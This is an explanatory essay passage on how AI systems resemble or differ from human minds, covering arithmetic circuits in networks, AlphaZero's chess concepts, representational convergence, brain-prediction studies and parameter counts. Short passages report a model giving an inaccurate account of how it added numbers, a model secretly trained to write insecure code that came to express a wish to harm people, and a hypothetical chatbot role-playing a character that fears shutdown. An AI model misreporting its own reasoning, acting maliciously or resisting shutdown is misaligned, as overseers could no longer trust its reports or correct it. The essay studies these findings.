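Karpathy adds that animals are under more pressure to be general, because failing at a task can kill them, while nothing comparable happens to a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry". This seems overstated. Animals lose nothing by being unable to count letters either, and many are narrow specialists. A more direct explanation for the counting error is that a model receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than ten letters, so it has to recall the spelling instead of reading it.

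The learning rules differ as well, since the known rules for synapses use only local information. Nobody knows the brain's full learning procedure, so it is hard to say how much this difference affects how a system thinks.

Hardware has a less direct influence, by making some methods easier than others. Silicon does not in itself make a mind alien, as the example of a simulated brain shows. But a person can keep only a handful of items in mind and has to rely on summaries and rules of thumb. A language model can access any token in its context directly, so it has less need for such shortcuts.

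People also have one body and one continuous life. Hunger, pain and tiredness affect what they want, and each day's experience changes their brains. As Karpathy describes it, a language model starts up from fixed weights, processes its tokens and then dies. Saved notes give it some continuity, but using them is more like reading a diary than remembering. In the interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy compares these systems to "ghosts or spirits" instead of animals, because they imitate what people have put on the internet. He thinks developers could and should make them more animal-like over time.

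All this makes it likely that trained systems differ from people somewhere, but it does not predict where or by how much. Learning to imitate human text also pushes them toward human ways of thinking. The best evidence comes from looking inside trained networks.

### A network that adds on a clock face

Researchers understand some small networks almost completely. Many of these do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value. For example, 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

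Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the network first memorised its training examples. It then gradually developed a general method alongside the memorised answers, and began to solve new problems when training removed those answers. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

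The general method turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls it the Clock algorithm. On a clock with p hours, it works like this:

1. Give each number a an angle w × a, where w = 2πk ÷ p and k is a whole number. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. Combine the coordinates of a and b to get those of a + b:
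   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)
3. Score every possible answer c by how closely its angle matches: score = cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible value.
4. Do the same on several circles with different values of k, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. In the sum 9 + 5, the 9 is at 270°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and the 5 is at 150°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60°, or two hours, so the answer 2 scores 1. The answer 3 is 30° away and scores 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

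The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. On a 113-hour clock, a neighbour would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1, so a slight inaccuracy could change the result. Adding circles widens the gap. On a second circle with k = 5, each hour of the 12-hour clock is 150°, and the answer 3 scores −0.87. Over the two circles, 3 totals 0 and the right answer totals 2. The best wrong answers, 0 and 4, total only 1. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes this way of combining circles, in similar two-layer networks, as a majority vote.

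The network learned its trigonometric method during training. It reaches the same answers as a person by a very different route, since a person would usually add 9 and 5 to get 14 and then subtract 12.

### How much the learning rule matters

Researchers can also use modular addition to test whether a different learning rule leads to a different way of thinking. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used many learning rules to train networks with two layers of 256 neurons to add on a 31-hour clock. One rule replaced the usual gradient with signals from a controller that pushed the network's output towards the right answer. Some rules led only to memorisation, but every rule that produced grokking led to the same method of adding angles.

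The learning rule affected how many neurons a network relied on. With a standard rule, the first layer relied on the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When the learning signal was equally strong for every neuron, that figure rose to about 254, and accuracy on new problems fell by about two percentage points. Networks that used fewer neurons adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, but they were more affected when neurons were deleted at random.

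*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that a different training algorithm produced weights with the same wave-like structure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures also relied on periodic features and trigonometric identities. For modular addition, the structure of the task seems to affect the learned solution more than the learning rule does.

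Networks don't always learn this method, though. *The Clock and the Pizza* describes an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that training settings can affect which method a network learns, and that a single network can contain both. Modular addition is also a tiny problem with an exact mathematical structure. Judging an argument or planning a project may allow many more solutions, in which case the learning rule could have more influence on which one a system learns.

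### How language models add

Large language models use some of the same geometry. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Position around the helix can represent a number's place in a cycle, while position along its length can represent the number's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm, and tested this by changing the models' internal activity.

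*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a related finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B represents numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point because they have the same last digit. The model also uses this system for months, weekdays and 24-hour times, although none of them is based on ten. The circles are unlike anything people learn at school, but their basis in ten matches the way people write numbers.

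In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, partly through a rule that *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives as "around 40 + around 50 is around 92". The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

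When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This mismatch is not very surprising, because nothing in pretraining required the model's explanation to match its calculation. It learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, while it learned to do arithmetic because correct answers reduced its prediction error.

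People also misreport how their own minds work. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their choices by citing plausible causes that had no influence. But someone who adds on paper and carries a 1 can accurately say so. A model's description of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it reasons as people do, even when the description is sensible and the answer is correct.

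### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues suspect that rules like Claude's are a sign of a wider problem. They propose that training a network to meet a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". The representation is fractured if the network handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms, such as separate ways of counting bricks and apples. It is entangled if abilities that should be independent interfere with each other, so that changing the hair colour in an image also changes the leaves in the background.

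The paper's main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returned its colour. Users chose one or more parents from the 15 images shown, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next generation by changing the networks' weights and sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users eventually arrived at a picture of a skull, which the site had never set as a goal.

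Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same structure, starting from random weights, until it drew practically the same skull. To compare how the two networks built up the skull, they displayed each neuron's activity across the picture as an image.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and different neurons controlled features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had no clear symmetry in its 12 inner layers and produced it only at the output. Changing some individual weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

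*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this difference formally. Two representations can match in every observation but still give different results under an intervention. Kumar and colleagues expect this difference to matter when a system has to go beyond its training data. A network that stores the two halves of a face separately can draw that face perfectly, but it has no basis for drawing a new symmetrical one.

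However, the experiment does not isolate the difference between evolution and gradient descent, because people guided the evolutionary search. People like symmetry, so their taste influenced the evolved network. In an earlier experiment, researchers ran the same evolutionary algorithm without human guidance, using Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that having no fixed goal matters more than using evolution.

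The examples are also very small. The paper analyses three images, the skull and two others, and each trained network learned only one. Training a network to draw thousands of skulls would put much more pressure on it to represent symmetry once and reuse it. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest it for future work.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is mostly indirect. In three attempts at each sum, GPT-3 always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always answered that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. An image generator from 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not do the same for an ape's. Kumar and colleagues argue that more training data may hide such fractures without removing them. That is possible, but Llama uses one mechanism for months, weekdays and times, which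 is direct evidence that at least some models reuse what they have learned.

People's knowledge can be fractured too. In 1985, Terezinha Carraher and colleagues studied five young street vendors in Brazil. The children answered 98% of arithmetic questions correctly while selling at their stalls, but only 37% when the researchers later gave them similar problems as plain sums. In this respect, models may differ from people only in degree.

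### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so it offers a way to study differences from human thinking that do not come from human text. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find ideas in its network that human players lacked and then teach them to grandmasters.

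They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with weaker sequences it had considered. They then looked for a direction that consistently distinguished the preferred sequence from the others. Two filters reduced the list:

- **Teachability.** Examples of the concept had to help an earlier version of AlphaZero choose the same moves in new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
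- **Novelty.** The concept had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in games between top human players. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

The researchers also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. In one late layer, the network's activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. This is a rough sign that AlphaZero's play contains something that human play lacks, though the difference is only about 5%.

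Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these results:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
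|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. The puzzles before and after were different and may not have been equally difficult. Schut and colleagues did not report a comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or luck.

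One puzzle illustrates AlphaZero's ideas. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where it provoked an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces. The grandmaster called the idea clever. The training failed to teach another concept, which involved valuing space over material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle beforehand but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards.

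Schut and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences, and these fit Karpathy's list well. Human players learn rules of thumb about piece values and king safety, while AlphaZero learned its own priorities. AlphaZero trained against itself, so it learned to choose moves that work against strong replies, whereas people sometimes choose a slightly worse move because a human opponent is likely to respond badly. People also get tired and like to finish a won game quickly, but AlphaZero's training did not reward quick wins.

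The results suggest that a system with a very different history can develop ideas that are new to experts but still understandable to them. However, the selection process favoured this outcome, because the first filter discarded concepts that were hard to teach even to another version of AlphaZero. The study therefore reveals little about how many of AlphaZero's ideas human players could not understand.

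### Whether uneven ability shows a different kind of mind

Language models in 2026 are uneven in ways that would be surprising in a person. They can complete software projects that take skilled people more than a day, but they are much worse at judging research. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which a model chooses between two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score that high about 4% of the time, so even the best model showed only weak signs of judgement.

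In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Her article, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reports that two other models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, small differences between models mean little, but the newer models' greater ability in other areas clearly did not carry over to this test.

Karpathy describes language models as more "spiky" or "jagged" than animals, depending on the details of their training. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify, which is a reason to expect this unevenness. He also believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it, which would make their weak research judgement a gap in training, but the company has other priorities.

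Some past gaps in models' abilities have closed, such as GPT-3's trouble with chickens. Human experts also have uneven abilities, and a brilliant mathematician might do badly on TASTE. Comparing the models' TASTE scores with their success in mathematics therefore proves little about what kind of minds they have.

Abilities seem to be connected differently in models and in people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a person who becomes skilled at AI research usually also learns to recognise promising ideas. Models can gain much of the technical skill without that judgement. This makes them less like humans, even if more training could remove the difference.

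One useful test would be to train a model to judge proposals in one field and see whether it improved in others. Broad improvement would suggest that the model had mainly lacked practice. Improvement only in the trained field would suggest that the model has a collection of separate skills where people seem to have a single ability. Researchers would still need to examine the model's internal mechanisms, because even equal scores in every field would not show that it judged proposals as people do.

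## What pulls trained systems towards human ways of thinking

Two things could make a trained system resemble people despite its very different history. One is imitation, since language models begin by learning to predict human writing. The other is that the world may be structured so that only a few ways of representing it work well, in which case brains and machines may arrive at similar ones.

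### Learning from human text

To predict text like the story of Ana's broken glasses, a model needs some representation of human psychology. It can also learn human errors, since pretraining rewards it for matching what people wrote.

People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Many accept "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", which is invalid because things other than flowers need water too. In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models, which reasoned better when the logical answer agreed with common knowledge.

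However, text records what people said, not how their brains produced it, so training a model to imitate text shapes its outputs more directly than its inner workings. This is how Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe the schoolbook method of addition while using a different one.

### Pope's argument for a narrow range of minds

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky compared the space of minds to a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Pope called this picture extremely misleading. Real data almost never fill a high-dimensional space evenly. They usually lie along thin strands with vast gaps between them, and he expects the same of the powerful minds that people could build in the near future. His argument has three main steps:

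1. Few learning processes work well. Researchers have tried evolved designs, networks that modify themselves and many other approaches, and mostly these did worse than standard training.
2. The process that won resembles the brain's. Pope describes both as mostly predicting the environment, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. AI developers were not trying to copy the brain, so he thinks evolution and human research found much the same solution.
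3. The choice of data is narrow too. Most of it is human text, largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Pope argues that once the learning process and the data are fixed, the resulting minds cannot vary much. He cites one experiment in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks and the combination worked, and another in which an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters was trained by adjusting only 40 values.

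Yudkowsky did not answer Pope's whole essay, but offered to respond to one point of Pope's choosing. There are good objections to the essay, though. The 40 directions in the second experiment came from first training the network normally and recording the path it took. The result shows that one network's path was simple, but it doesn't show that different networks end up close together. Forty values also leave plenty of room for variety, because even with ten settings each they allow 10⁴⁰ combinations.

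Even if trained systems closely resemble each other, they could all differ from people in the same way. The second step of Pope's argument is meant to rule this out, but nobody knows the brain's full learning procedure. The third step is stronger, because human text clearly shapes language models. Both steps also assume that reinforcement learning stays a small part of training.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

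In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) presented the best-known evidence that different networks converge. They proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, and the hypothesis treats images and sentences as those shadows.

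A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and similar lists mean that the network treats the inputs as similar. The lists from two networks can have different lengths and meanings, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network places close together:

1. Take a collection of pictures with captions. Give the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language network.
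2. For each picture, find the ten other pictures whose lists are most similar to its own. Do the same for its caption among the captions.
3. Count how many of the ten neighbours are the same in both cases, and divide by ten.
4. Average the results over the whole collection.

If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, that item scores 0.2. Two networks would score 1 if all ten neighbours matched for every item. In a collection of 1,024 items, unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

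Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, although none of the language models had learned from images. The highest score was only 0.16, which means that fewer than two in ten neighbours were shared, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

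They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also show mathematically how the convergence could happen. Some networks learn to make the similarity of two things equal to this quantity:

similarity of a and b = ln [P(a given b) ÷ P(a)]

Here P(a) is how often a appears, and P(a given b) is how often it appears close to b. Suppose snow appears in 2% of scenes but in 40% of scenes with skis. The similarity of snow and skis is then ln 20, or about 3.0. If every scene produced exactly one picture and one description, with nothing lost, the frequencies would be the same in both, and a network trained on either the pictures or the descriptions would learn 3.0.

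Colours are one example. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and separately by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

Real descriptions leave things out, though. No picture, for example, fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that such gaps limit convergence. They also note that researchers often try to build systems that mimic people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds would work.

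### Disputes over the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, so it will be high partly by chance.

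To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer had the right ones, and recalculated the best match each time. They then counted only the part of the real score above a threshold that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed. If that threshold is 0.20 and the real score is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

The correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. For one of them, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The result for shared neighbours also weakens an objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that the apparent agreement may partly reflect spurious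 correlations, because it held after the correction, which was designed to remove chance matches.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because the collection contains nothing closer. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. With more cars to choose from, a vision model might match a car to others in the same pose, while a language model matches it to others of the same make.

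The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They concluded that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the rival studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among millions of items than among a thousand, so the fall that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly a matter of scale. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for layers can remove too much. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and similarity into one of −0.85. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging on overall distances.

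Researchers also disagree about whether stronger language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that those that scored higher on reasoning benchmarks no longer did. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) traced much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed ones written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement, so the shared structure may matter more for knowledge of the world than for reasoning.

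The evidence supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which capable models agree broadly on which things belong together. With good captions, vision and language models now score above 0.3 for agreement, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these scores compare networks with each other, and two networks can agree without either being like a brain.

### Predicting brain activity

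If brains share the same representation of reality, better models should match brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the more specific predictions that the match should improve with model size, the range of training tasks, and training on several kinds of data, such as text and images.

To test how well a language model matches the brain, researchers record people's brain activity as they read sentences, and give the model the same sentences. They then fit a weighted sum of the model's internal values to each brain signal, and test its predictions on sentences left out of the fitting. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models this way. On some datasets, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to predict, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word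 also tended to predict brain activity better.

In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed three of the datasets used in such work and found simpler explanations for much of the success. Brain signals change slowly, so two measurements taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had often divided the data at random, which put neighbouring measurements in both the fitting and the test sets. With random splits, a feature that captured only closeness in time outperformed the language models. On one dataset, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words explained most of what trained models could predict with a fairer split.

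A good prediction therefore shows that a model contains information related to the brain signal, but that information can be as basic as sentence length. Gröger and colleagues add that studies comparing models with brains also often report the best-matching layer, which inflates the scores in the same way.

### Grid cells and the choices of researchers

Grid cells are neurons that help mammals keep track of where they are. As an animal moves, each cell fires at many locations, which form a regular triangular pattern. Several teams reported that networks trained to track their own position developed similar units. These results looked like strong evidence that a shared task leads brains and machines to the same mechanism.

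In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network had to calculate its position in a simulated square 2.2 metres wide from a starting point and a stream of velocities. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those developed activity resembling grid cells. That figure is generous, because a network counted if it had a single suitable unit, and the search concentrated on settings already known to produce grid cells.

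Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on how the researchers chose to represent position in the output. Networks trained to give position as coordinates, or as a distance and an angle, learned the task without grid cells. Grid-like patterns appeared reliably only when each output unit had to be active around one location and suppressed in a ring around it. The output units were supposed to represent place cells, but real place cells have no such ring, and one cell can respond to many locations.

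The grid's spacing also depended on how wide the researchers made the active area. Real brains have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, but almost every network developed just one group.

The earlier teams knew what grid cells looked like and had chosen settings that produced them. A match would be much stronger evidence if researchers predicted a pattern from a model before anyone had seen it in a brain. The study also shows that thousands of networks can solve the same problem without using the brain's solution.

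### Predicting human choices

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues took a more direct approach by training a model to predict what people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. A critical paper, also called *Centaur*, acknowledges that the model predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

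The New York Times (2025) reports that in games similar to rock, paper, scissors, people can learn to predict a human opponent but struggle when a statistical formula generates the moves. Centaur showed the same pattern when tested, and Binz took this as a sign that it had picked up something important about human thought.

The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that, in other tests, Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times to be very unlike a person's. According to Science (2025), critics pointed out that it could respond at superhuman speed and recall far more digits than people, who can usually hold only about seven in mind.

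Centaur may also have relied on patterns in its training data. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a later study in which researchers replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A. Centaur often still gave the answers that suited the original tasks.

Two systems can respond similarly to the same situations without similar internal processes producing those responses. Centaur responds much as humans do, at least in familiar experiments, but there is little evidence that its internal processes are similar to theirs.

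A good predictor can still help researchers look for mechanisms. In one experiment, people chose between products that several experts had rated. A language model produced the explanation that a participant had counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model, which explained people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study. Centaur fitted the choices better still, which suggested that the new explanation was incomplete.

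### Models as players of human roles

Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should think of a chatbot as playing a role. Pretraining exposes a model to an enormous range of human characters, and a conversation narrows down which one would plausibly speak next. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A language model can give convincingly human answers without ever picking an object. If someone makes it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well.

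Shanahan and his colleagues point out that if a model could act in the world, role-playing a character who fears being switched off could lead it to do as much harm as really having that fear.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, develop this idea and collect evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in a story. It can then make sense to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals without attributing them to the network itself.

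This view explains some otherwise strange results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. The same training did not have this effect when users in the training examples asked for insecure code, because writing it was then a sign of following instructions.

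Evidence also comes from inside the models, which use many of the same internal features for the Assistant as for human characters in their training text. When researchers artificially activated a feature for sarcasm or secrecy, the Assistant became sarcastic or secretive. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

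Errors that people rarely make are harder for the theory to explain. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent character but lacked the ability, much as an author may write a character badly. That is plausible, but if human-like errors are attributed to the character and all others to the model's failure to portray it, few errors could count against the theory.

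Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's traits can spread beyond its role. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and a request to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The version without later training usually gave the two results about equal chances. If the model simulated the Assistant only during the Assistant's turns, it should not favour either result.

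Some of the likeness is also deliberate. Anthropic acknowledges in *The persona selection model*, a summary of the work, that it trains Claude to talk to users warmly and conversationally. Claude's friendly manner is therefore weak evidence that human-likeness arises by itself.

### What more reinforcement learning changes

Imitation should matter less as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, because reinforcement learning rewards results whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. AlphaZero is an extreme case, with no human text or play to imitate. But language models start reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining, and training may adapt those habits more easily than it builds new ones.

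The evidence on how much reinforcement learning adds is mixed. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. In those cases, training mainly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce. Marks and colleagues cite a contrary result from the same year, in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

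Reinforcement learning also seems to change the form of a model's reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It learned to check its work and try alternatives, but its written reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek found that rewarding a later model for keeping to one language made its reasoning easier for people to read but slightly reduced its performance.

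Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that their theory did not seem to have become less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. They based this on experience with the models rather than measurement. They expect that much more reinforcement learning will create more opportunities for behaviour that does not come from any human-like character, especially if the tasks are unlike anything people do, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once.

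The text that models imitate now includes a great deal about earlier AI systems, and Marks and colleagues think new models may learn from it how an assistant behaves. A model could then imitate its training text faithfully and still become less like a person.

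## How parameters and synapses are counted

*Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a representative of Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, compared parameters to the neural connections in the human brain. Anyone with a copy of a model can count its parameters exactly. Researchers have to estimate the number of synapses in a human brain from tiny samples, because nobody has ever counted them all.

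### Counting the parameters in a layer

In a basic layer of a neural network, each output has one weight for every input and usually a bias, a parameter that the layer adds to the weighted sum. A layer with 4 inputs and 3 outputs has 4 × 3 = 12 weights and 3 biases, or 15 parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,001,000 parameters. Doubling both the inputs and the outputs roughly quadruples the count, which is why large models have so many parameters.

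A language model's parameter count is the total number of parameters in its many layers and in the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. A dense model uses nearly all its parameters to process each token, so one number describes its size well.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of each layer into small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Each model therefore has two parameter counts, one for its total parameters and one for its active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token.

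Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 of these experts in almost every layer. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes what happens when a token reaches such a layer:

1. A small component called the router gives each of the 896 experts a score for that token.
2. The layer picks the 16 experts with the highest scores, after a correction specific to each expert.
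3. Each of the 16 processes the token, and the layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher.
4. Two shared experts, which process every token, add their own output.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. Readers can check this figure using the model's published dimensions, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists. Each expert has three grids of weights, and each grid connects 3,584 numbers with 3,072 others, so an expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million, parameters. There are 896 experts in each of 92 layers, so the experts alone have about 2.72 trillion parameters, or 97% of the total.

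The active count is much smaller. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for any one token, less than 4% of its total. About 49 billion of these are in the 16 experts that the token goes to in each of 92 layers. The rest are in the shared experts and other parts that every token uses, such as the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. The next token may go to different experts, so a long text can use far more of the model than a single token does.

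Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral introduced in October 2026, has a similar design. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), the model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Its predecessor had 675 billion, of which 41 billion were active. The total grew by 48% but the active count by only 20%, so how fast models seem to be growing can depend considerably on which count is used.

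Even the active parameter count depends on a convention. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31,749,975,232 parameters. Its active count is 3.31 billion without the table that turns tokens into numbers and 3.75 billion with it. One reason to leave the table out is that each token uses only one of its roughly 163,000 rows. The 13% difference is small compared with the uncertainties about the brain.

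Kimi K3 was the world's largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) when it came out, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* puts the previous Chinese leaders, LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters each. ITBear's *Grok 5延迟发布，马斯克押注6万亿参数与规模定律* (2026) reports that Grok 5, from Elon Musk's AI company, is late and that Musk is betting on 6 trillion parameters.

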